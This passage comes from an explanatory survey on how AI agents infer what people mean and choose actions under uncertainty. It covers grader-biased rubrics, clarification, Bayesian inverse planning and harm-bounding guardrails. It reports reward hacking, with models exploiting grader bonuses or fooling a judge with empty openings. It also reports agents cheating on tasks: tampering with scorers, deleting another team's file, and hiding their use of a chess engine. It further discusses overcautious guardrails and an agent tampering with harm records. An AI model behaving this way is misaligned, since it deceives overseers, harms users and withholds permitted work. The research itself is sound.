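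Real graders have many biases at once, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known ones. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a certain harmless-looking feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself, and trained a small model on the grader's score plus the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus. This could make its answers much worse. Training on medical questions with an unbiased grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

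In the instruction-following experiments, the model began exploiting certain favoured words at about step 116 but didn't begin exploiting self-praise until about step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, so ordinary learning reinforced them, whereas self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. If this explanation is right, a model first exploits the biases most associated with good answers, and a short trial run could easily miss the others.

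*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports the most extreme case. A model in training stopped solving problems and produced only opening lines such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader, a language model with 72 billion parameters, consistently rewarded them.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong grader with those from the original model. Three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when asked without the rubric which answer was better overall. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for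 conciseness.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include, which is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. In the sample Mahmoud and colleagues classified, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to features an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent to checking facts or avoiding faults. During training, the model satisfied more of the criteria for content (up from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent) and slightly fewer of those for accuracy and avoiding faults. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

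This evidence is limited because the judges were language models, and they were compared with human experts only on marking single criteria, not on overall preferences. Each experiment also used only one training run. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, and HealthBench's physician-written rubrics had a similar but smaller imbalance.

### Repairs and their measured effect

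The most direct fix is to use a better grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, training still lowered overall quality, as judged without a rubric, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The stronger grader costs much more to run.

Developers can also stop training earlier if they know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the model learns. In all four main experiments, this measure was at its best within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score was highest at or near the end of training. Stopping when the measure is at its best limits the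 damage but does not correct the reward.

Other repairs change the grader or the rubric. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes retraining the grader on empty openings marked as wrong, which made it much harder to fool with such openings. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, because most other methods act only during training and leave the faults in place.

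*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 per cent on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. Leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. The method somewhat resembles considering several interpretations of an instruction, because the model has to do reasonably well under many versions of the reward. But every version draws its criteria from the same list, so the method cannot add requirements missing from that list.

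## How accurately language models infer what people mean

Every method in the previous section depended on a language model's reading of somebody's words. An agent that takes its goal from a posterior needs both the most likely reading and the probabilities of the others. Suppose 100 people type "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". Seventy want the lowest price including a suitcase, and thirty are travelling without one. A model that always chooses the suitcase reading is right 70 times, whether it gives that reading a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Only 0.7 is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the readings the model gives that probability are right. Whether the agent should ask about the suitcase also depends on how much a wrong ticket would cost.

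### Picking the right reading

Language models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous request without mentioning others. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings instead, with an answer for each. The training rewarded covering more of the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and penalised spurious alternatives when it was clear. The trained models covered more valid answers than the baselines, both in answering questions and in translating sentences into formal code. Their lists provide the candidate readings needed for a posterior over what the person meant, but not the probability of each reading.

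Inferring a goal that nobody has stated is harder. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and triggers overdraft fees. To test this kind of failure, they generated 500 planning problems in which a person has two to six goals and a few false beliefs about the starting situation, and a robot has been told only some of the goals. They give a language model the robot's goals, the actual starting situation, the person's beliefs about it and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, then ask it to list all of the person's goals.

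Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the small open models tested, found between 44 and 75 per cent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It listed all the goals and nothing else in only 12 to 52 per cent of the problems it finished. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a plan also has by-products, and the plan alone may not show which effects the person wanted. The leading commercial models are much more capable and might do considerably better.

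The right goal is often among a model's top few guesses even when it isn't the first, so an agent that keeps only the first guess discards a lot of useful information. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports simulations in which a small language model's first guess was right 56 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right goal 87 per cent of the time. A larger model's first guess was right only 45 per cent of the time, although it made slightly fewer mistakes when helping (11.4 per interaction instead of 13.1).

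### Attaching probabilities to the readings

Getting probabilities out of a language model is easy. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a question and a set of possible readings, and tells it to assign the readings probabilities that add up to 1. Checking these probabilities is harder, because researchers need many cases in which they know what somebody meant. Searches in early December 2026 found no study that reports how well calibrated such probabilities are for people's intentions.

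One reason for doubt is that a posterior should depend on the evidence and not its wording, but a language model's answers can change with the wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds together the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing, such as different ways of saying "urgent", but notes that even these totals may change with the prompt. The planning problems suggest that the effect can be large. Sikes and Sreedharan used two prompts with the same information and slightly different wording. In one type of problem, Qwen3.5-27B found 66 per cent of the hidden goals with one prompt and 48 per cent with the other. The model listed goals rather than giving probabilities, but a stable posterior seems unlikely to produce such different lists.

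Until somebody measures a language model's calibration directly, its probability estimates are best treated as a rough ranking. That may be enough to choose between two flights, but it is a weak basis for a rule that blocks an action when the probability of harm exceeds one in a thousand.

### Knowing when to ask

An assistant that receives a vague request can ask a question, proceed on a stated assumption, or proceed as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into these three categories. Stating the assumption at least lets the user correct it, though often only after the agent has done the work.

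Models differ widely in how often they ask users for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information and could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the session, respectively. By then, a wrong assumption could already have shaped much of the work. Newer models have since replaced all three.

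Agents can also ask poor questions. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in the questions that agents put to a simulated user. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent of theirs. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26 per cent of trials overall and 48 per cent of those in which the task failed. The agents performed worse than they did with complete instructions, even though the simulated user could supply the missing information.

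Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their alternative is a training method with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how useful the reply was, by comparing how probable a fixed reference model finds the correct answer with and without it:

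reward = ln P(correct answer | request, reply) − ln P(correct answer | request).

If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the question scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the question scores 0.

Training of this general kind seems to help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model that decided correctly whether to ask for clarification on 83.95 per cent of the vague and complete instructions in a test set called IN3, the highest of the methods compared. It asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions, but this figure is less informative because a model that always asks would score 100 per cent. These instructions were short, and long tasks bring further complications. *AM-Bench* (2026), which varies the information given for 48 agent tasks, found that changing the software around a model can raise one model's success rate and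 lower another's. Researchers therefore can't attribute an agent's success on vague tasks to its language model alone.

Asking good questions also doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because it can learn that requests to book travel usually need a follow-up question without estimating what a particular traveller wants.

### CLIPS: a language model that only scores the words

In a hybrid approach, a separate program does the inverse planning described earlier, and the language model estimates only how probable a person's words would be if they had a certain plan in mind. According to Tan, the work is divided this way because language models handle a wide variety of phrasing well but are unreliable at planning and at reasoning about other minds.

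*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal.

1. CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, on the assumption that the person expects the assistant to do its share. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each action. CLIPS doesn't fix the rationality parameter β, but considers a range of values.
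3. It takes the next steps of each plan, keeps those worth mentioning, such as fetching a key, and forms the short commands that the person might want to convey.
4. The language model sees a few examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences. It then estimates how probable the person's actual words are for each command, and CLIPS averages over the commands.
5. CLIPS applies Bayes' rule to the person's actions and words, which gives a posterior over the goals.
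6. It chooses the help with the lowest expected cost under that posterior.

In one of the household problems, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't mention a number, so the assistant has to infer it from the plates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is equally likely to be laying the table for three or for four, and that her request has a probability of 0.2 either way. Stopping after three plates has a probability of 0.6 if she wants three places and 0.1 if she wants four. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 for three places and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 for four, so the posterior for three places is 0.06 / 0.07, or about 0.86.

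CLIPS leaves its own actions out of step 5. If it counted them as evidence about the person's plan, it might infer from having stood still so far that the person's goal required no help.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a simulated maze, where a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors and asks for help with keys or doors. They gave the same problems to 100 people and to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

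| Who or what inferred the goal | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS using only the words | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V alone | 0.29 | 0.10 |

GPT-4V did little better than chance, which would be 0.25 with four gems, although it was far larger than the language model inside CLIPS. In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the words alone and 0.25 from the actions alone. GPT-4V was not tested on the household problems.

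The comparison with GPT-4V favours CLIPS in some ways. CLIPS had an exact description of the maze, while GPT-4V had to read it from a picture, so GPT-4V's low score partly reflects trouble with spatial reasoning. GPT-4V is also an old model. Tan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, and the person in them behaves much as CLIPS's model of humans assumes a cooperative person would. The comparison with the two reduced versions of CLIPS is fairer, because all three had the same maze and planner. It shows that words and actions together are much better evidence than either alone.

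CLIPS also can't handle many goals, because it goes through every combination of goal, plan and command. It doesn't ask questions either. The posterior shows when a question would be useful, but Tan and colleagues leave asking them to future work.

### Later hybrids

Later systems return more of the work to the language model. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes what a person might believe or want and estimates every probability, such as how likely someone with a given belief is to take a given action. Bayesian inference only combines the estimates. With the language model doing the rest, the system needs no hand-built planner or fixed list of goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes LAIP, which was more accurate overall than GPT-4 and earlier text-based hybrids on 300 scenarios about a person looking for objects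 in an apartment.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see the same construction from different sides. For each structure the person might be trying to build, a language model predicts their next action and compares it with what they did. The robot's planner and the part that talks to the person both use the resulting probabilities, which the system updates whenever the person places or removes a block or sends a message.

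Adding Bayes' rule to a language model doesn't always improve its accuracy. In the simulations with the small language model, an earlier hybrid called GOOD was right on its first guess 56.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the language model alone. A newer hybrid, BALI, did better than the small model, especially when the robot had no list of possible goals. The more probabilities a hybrid takes from a language model, the more its posterior depends on that model's calibration, which researchers have yet to measure.

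### Pleasing a rater and explaining a speaker

CLIPS used older "base" models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to please users. Tan and colleagues chose them for their "more diffuse probabilities". The suitcase example shows why training a model to please users might concentrate its probabilities too much.

A model that learns by prediction gets a score of ln q when it gives probability q to what actually comes next. If 70 per cent of people making the same request want a suitcase, its average score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Suppose the model is then trained to act on one reading of the request and earns one point whenever the user is pleased. It averages 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points if it assumes a suitcase 70 per cent of the time, and 0.7 if it always assumes one. This training therefore pushes it towards always acting on the more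 common reading, although 30 per cent of users want something else. The model may be able to state the 70/30 split when asked, but it no longer gives its answers in those proportions. Developers can limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

Training on ratings can also reward a model for interpreting people's intentions in ways they like to hear, even when those interpretations are wrong. For example, a manager who asks for help with a harsh email may want to humiliate a colleague, but she will probably prefer an assistant that describes her aim as "setting clear expectations", and a rater might too.

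Bengio proposes instead to train a model to explain why people said what they said. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared this to a psychologist, who considers the motives and culture behind a speaker's words rather than simply believing them. Training would favor a flattering account of the email only if that account also predicted the manager's other messages and what she did next.

The two kinds of training are less different than they sound. An ordinary language model must also learn something about people's motives to predict what they will write, and later training may change what it reports more than what it has learned. Researchers could compare the two by testing them on people whose intentions are known, but so far LawZero's version is supported only by argument.

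### Understanding an intention and acting on it

An agent can correctly infer what someone wants and still do something else, so tests of cheating, which measure actions, are weak evidence about inference. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8 per cent.

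Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating score, at 62.8 per cent. He says the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Small differences between the best models therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

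In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent might do this because it failed to infer that the user would object, or because it inferred this and went ahead anyway. The test counts both as cheating. A low score could likewise come from better understanding or from firmer training against shortcuts. Because the test is about shortcuts, it is weak evidence of how well a model would interpret a vague request for a flight.

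Changing an instruction can help to show whether a model misunderstood what was meant or understood and ignored it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that he was evaluating "your ability to play chess" and gave it access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. This fits his suggestion that the model had counted its tools as part of its ability. But the model may also have guessed his intention from the start and avoided the engine only when the rule became explicit. Its failure to disclose the engine makes this second explanation harder to dismiss.

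When a model breaks an instruction that is almost impossible to misread, misunderstanding is probably not the reason. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs when the prompt didn't forbid it. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more. The rate may have fallen because the models understood the rules better or because of the threat of failure. Most of the remaining cheating looks like disregard for a clear instruction.

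The agents' written reasoning gives mixed evidence about whether they recognise that cheating is not what people want. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cheating episodes, and suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models faced an impossible sorting task and often admitted that their way of passing the tests was dishonest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise describes agents that refer in their reasoning to an instruction not to cheat and then break it.

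LawZero's scaffold would close part of this gap, because program code would connect the estimate of what people mean to the agent's choice of action. But the agent would still act on the estimate when it was wrong.

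## Choosing actions when several goals remain probable

To choose an action, an agent needs more than a posterior over goals, even a perfectly calibrated one. In the framework of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), it also needs a loss function, which scores each action under each possible state of the world, and a decision rule, which selects an action from those scores, for example by minimising the average or worst-case loss. Two agents with the same posterior can therefore behave very differently if their loss functions or decision rules differ.

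### Four rules for one instruction

Suppose a woman tells an assistant to "clear the old files" on her computer. She may want it to delete them, archive them, or delete only temporary files. The table gives invented probabilities for these readings and shows how much she would value each action under each reading.

| Action | She meant delete (60%) | She meant archive (30%) | She meant temporary files only (10%) | Expected value | Worst case |
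|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files | 10 | −50 | −100 | −19 | −100 |
| Archive them | 6 | 10 | −5 | 6.1 | −5 |
| Delete only temporary files | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 2 |

An agent that acts on the most likely goal deletes the files, because deletion has the highest value in the first column. It ignores both the 40 per cent chance that she meant something else and the size of the loss if she did, so it would delete the files even if the −100 were −100,000.

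An agent that maximises expected value archives the files, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 6.1. Archiving is the best action under only one reading, which is not the most likely, but it does little damage under any of them. This rule depends heavily on accurate probabilities. If the other two readings stay in the ratio of 3 to 1, deletion becomes the best choice once the probability of the first reading exceeds about 94.5 per cent. If an overconfident model assigned that reading 95 per cent instead of 60, the agent would therefore delete her files under this rule too.

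An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case across the plausible goals deletes only the temporary files, because that is worth at least 2 whatever she meant. If it ignored the interpretation with a probability of 10 per cent, it would choose archiving instead. That interpretation would change the agent's choice even if its probability were one in a million, so someone has to set a probability below which the agent may ignore an interpretation.

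A guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and harm means destroying files that she wanted to keep. Deletion has a 40 per cent chance of causing harm, so the guardrail blocks it. If harm also includes moving a file that she wanted left where it was, archiving has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm and the guardrail blocks that too. The guardrail doesn't rank the actions it allows, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

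The assistant could also ask her what she meant. If her answer lets the assistant take the right action, worth 10, and the interruption subtracts 1, asking is worth 9 under every reading. That beats both archiving, with an expected value of 6.1, and the worst-case rule's guaranteed 2. But an agent that considers only the most likely goal expects 10 from deletion, so it deletes without asking. The theory of why agents ask or accept shutdown builds on this comparison.

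Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward under many candidate reward functions is the same as planning with their average, weighted by probability. In the file example, an agent certain of a single goal that scored the three actions at −19, 6.1 and 2.8 would make the same choice. Under this rule, uncertainty about the goal changes behaviour only if the agent can learn more before it acts. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning for the robot that avoided lava.

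### A reference point for the worst case

A technical problem with worst-case planning is that adding the same number to every value in one column can change which action has the best worst case, even though it changes none of the woman's preferences under that reading. The action with the highest expected value stays the same, because every action's expected value changes by the same amount. The next table sets one action at a time to zero under all three readings and shifts the other values in each column to match.

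| Action set to zero | Worst case for deleting | Worst case for archiving | Worst case for temporary files | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files | 0 | −4 | −8 | Delete |
| Archive them | −95 | 0 | −8 | Archive |
| Delete only temporary files | −110 | −15 | 0 | Temporary files |

The rule picks the reference action, whose value is set to zero, unless another action is better under every plausible reading of what the human wants. If deleting the files is carelessly chosen as the reference, an agent designed to be cautious can therefore delete them.

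Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting position the same value under every reward, which makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. The second is the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training, and the third adjusts for how much reward was available overall under each candidate. The training average worked best in their simulated grid. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. For the file assistant, the obvious reference point is leaving the computer alone. If the values in the first table already measure the improvement over doing nothing, deleting the temporary files is the cautious action.

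### Comparing what is at stake under different readings

Maximising expected value has a different weakness, which is that rescaling one column can change the agent's choice. Multiplying every value in the third column by ten gives −1,000, −50 and 100. This doesn't change the ranking within that column or the gambles the woman would accept if that reading were right. But the expected values become −109 for deleting, 1.6 for archiving and 11.8 for temporary files, so the agent now deletes only the temporary files.

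In standard utility theory, numbers represent a person's preferences, but the preferences don't fix the unit, so multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant leaves the preferences unchanged. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. The claim that Alice has twice as much at stake as Bob has no meaning given only their separate utility functions. An agent that averages over possible goals needs this kind of comparison, because it has to weigh a gain under one goal against a loss under another.

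When the possible goals are different readings of one person's request, designers can often measure them all in the same unit by choosing an outcome whose value doesn't depend on which reading is right. An interruption can be the unit if it annoys the woman equally whatever she meant. A value of −100 for losing the files then means that the loss would be as bad for her as a hundred interruptions, and multiplying one column by ten would change the preferences it describes. Money or hours of repair work could also serve as the unit.

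The simple rule from the first section, which scores an action by its probability of achieving the person's goal, avoids utilities by counting every goal as either achieved or not. This also puts all goals on the same scale, though crudely. If each goal is satisfied only by its matching action, the scores are 0.6 for deleting, 0.3 for archiving and 0.1 for temporary files. The agent therefore picks deletion, and only the limit on harm can stop it.

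The problem is harder when the hypotheses are moral theories, which may share no outcome that could serve as a common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that if one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets undue influence. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first room contains a collapsed person, and the second has an even chance of containing four people. The robot is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory, which scores the first room at −2 and the second at −1. It gives 1 per cent to a theory of absolute duties, which scores the first at −1,000 and the second at −10,000. The expected values are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot enters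 the first. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for cases like this, where a very improbable theory determines the choice because its values are so large.

Some solutions rescale every hypothesis before averaging. Range normalisation makes the difference in value between the best and worst options the same under each hypothesis. Variance normalisation instead equalises the spread of all the options' values around their mean. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively prefer variance normalisation because they think it comes closest to giving every theory equal influence. Either method cancels the factor of ten in the file example.

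Rescaling also removes real differences in what is at stake. If the woman meant "delete", the best and worst actions differ by only 8 points, while under the third reading they differ by 110. Range normalisation makes these differences equal. The agent still archives, but it would now delete the files once the probability of the first reading passes about 66 per cent, rather than 94.5 per cent. Designers who have a meaningful common unit would therefore do better to keep it.

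Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend rescaling over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each one is. Rescaling within each decision can produce circular choices, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The broader method should also do better in the file example, because losing files can still matter more than most other requests.

An option the agent would never choose can also change its decision. Suppose the first reading has a probability of 70 per cent and the agent rescales by range within this one decision, so it deletes the files. If someone adds the option of wiping the whole disk, worth −10,000 under every reading, the ranges become equal and the agent archives the files instead. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation can avoid this kind of effect if it also respects unanimous preferences and lets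 more than one hypothesis count.

Voting is another solution. Ecoffet and Lehman give each moral theory the same budget of votes to spend over time, and weight the votes by the agent's confidence in the theory. This stops a theory from gaining influence because it scores actions on a larger scale, but it also gives a theory no extra influence when more is at stake under it. The agent may also never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. Their alternative calculates the votes from each theory's preferences, rescaled by variance, which prevents tactical voting.

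Szabo and colleagues instead change how the agent averages. Their "highest median" rule scores each action by its median value across the theories, weighted by their probabilities, and they prove that it is never fanatical. In the file example, this rule makes the assistant delete the files, because the first reading has more than half the probability and so supplies the median for every action. The 40 per cent chance of a serious loss does not affect the choice. They also propose a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. Dropping the top and bottom 10 per cent of the probability makes the assistant archive the files, with or without the factor of ten, but only because this removes the third reading.

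These rules keep an agent from being swayed by numbers that are large only because of an arbitrary unit. But they also make it ignore a small chance of a real disaster, which a safety rule should catch.

### Rejecting whatever a plausible theory calls harmful

In February 2024, Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed a rule that avoids most of these comparisons by considering only whether an action does major harm. The agent should reject an action a in context c if there is any theory h for which

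P(h and harm | a, c, data) > threshold.

This probability is the posterior of the theory multiplied by the probability of harm if the theory is true. In the file example, deletion scores 0.3 under the second reading and 0.1 under the third, so with a threshold of 0.05 either reading is enough to block it. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, the agent will not act.

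In Bengio's proposal, the system would interpret a written description of harm, as in the later guardrails. The description might come from a democratic process. Bengio does not want people to define harm by labelling examples, because a network could fit the examples too closely and fail to learn the idea behind them.

Bengio sees a missing theory as the main danger. Wrongly including an implausible theory only makes a network more cautious, but overlooking the correct one can make it confidently wrong. Suppose the woman has a folder called "Old" with her only copies of some photographs, and she wants the assistant to move that folder to another disk. None of the three readings covers this, so the rule can't protect the photographs. Training may not reveal the gap, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it for checking. Bengio suggests deliberately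 exploring unlikely theories and making sure the system considers every theory in the human literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too.

### A bound on harm, and its price

A few months later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They use the analogy of a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as that person's. Since some members are wiser than others, the estimate should also account for how plausible each theory is.

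Their simpler theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed process, that the list of theories is countable and without duplicates, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, the true theory has the highest posterior after enough data. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Its product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is no larger, so its predicted harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

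An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. In the file example, the second reading has a third of the total (0.3 out of 0.9) and the last has a tenth (0.1 out of 1). With α = 0.2 the agent would ignore the last reading, and with α = 0.05 it would keep all three. The agent then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory it has kept.

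This highest prediction is at least the true probability of harm, at every step, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof uses the fact that evidence is unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. The probability that the theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The condition requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and designers want 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in 100,000. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description and the true theory takes 30 bits to describe, α must be below about one in 100 billion. The agent must then consider extremely improbable theories, some of which will probably predict harm from almost any action.

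Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward, so there are 1,024 theories to consider. The game "explodes" if a single reward passes a limit, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

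| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst theory kept, α close to 0 | Blocked almost every action, so few explosions and little reward |
| Worst theory kept, α in the middle | Similar to averaging, sometimes safer and sometimes not |
| Worst theory kept, α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, with frequent explosions |
| Average over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit on harm, frequent ones with a loose limit |
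| The true theory, which a real agent wouldn't know | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10 per cent |

Even an agent with perfect knowledge is likely to cause an explosion eventually if the limit on each action's risk is too loose. If it takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times, the chance of an explosion is about 93 per cent. The game also gives no clear evidence that the worst-theory rule is better than averaging across competing theories. The log-odds guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 also uses averaging. At the very low α that the theorem requires, the worst-theory rule blocked nearly everything useful.

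The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories under which harmless actions count as harmful may fit any amount of data. For example, no record of past actions rules out the theory that anything people don't understand is dangerous. The paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the agent evidence against such theories. Without a solution, developers would be tempted to raise α until the agent became useful, which would give up the guarantee.

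Caution is clearly better when evidence can't separate two theories. As long as the system for recording harm works, "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. An agent that picked one might pick the wrong one and learn to tamper with the records. With a small enough α, the worst-theory rule very probably keeps both, and if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm, the agent has a reason not to tamper even once. The same reasoning could help if a predictor's "she wants this" really means "observers would say that she wants this".

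### Several people who want different things

Suppose the old files are on a drive that ten colleagues share. Six want to delete them, three want to archive them and one wants to delete only the temporary files. If everyone's values are comparable and count equally, the averages are the same as in the first table, and archiving again has the highest average, 6.1.

The decision is still different, because all three columns of the table now describe what someone wants. When the assistant was unsure about one woman, only one column described her wishes, and a question could reveal which. Now, if the assistant archives the files, the colleague who wanted them left alone certainly loses out. An agent that treats this disagreement as uncertainty will look for a correct answer that more evidence can't provide. If the assistant already knows what everyone wants, asking doesn't help. The best action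 is still worth 6.1, and an interruption that lowers the value for each person by 1 reduces this to 5.1, whereas asking the woman raised the value to 9.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people whose rewards it doesn't know. The robot needs a social welfare function, a rule for combining their rewards. In the example, adding the rewards favours archiving, while maximising the reward of the worst-off person favours deleting only the temporary files. These rules resemble expected value and worst-case planning, but the choice between them is about fairness rather than attitude to risk.

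People who disagree may also have a reason to mislead the assistant. When the woman is the only user, she gains nothing by misrepresenting her wishes, because the assistant is trying to serve them. But a colleague who wants only the temporary files gone could deliberately use the same multiplication as before, exaggerating every gain and loss tenfold. An assistant that adds up the reports would then do what that colleague wants.

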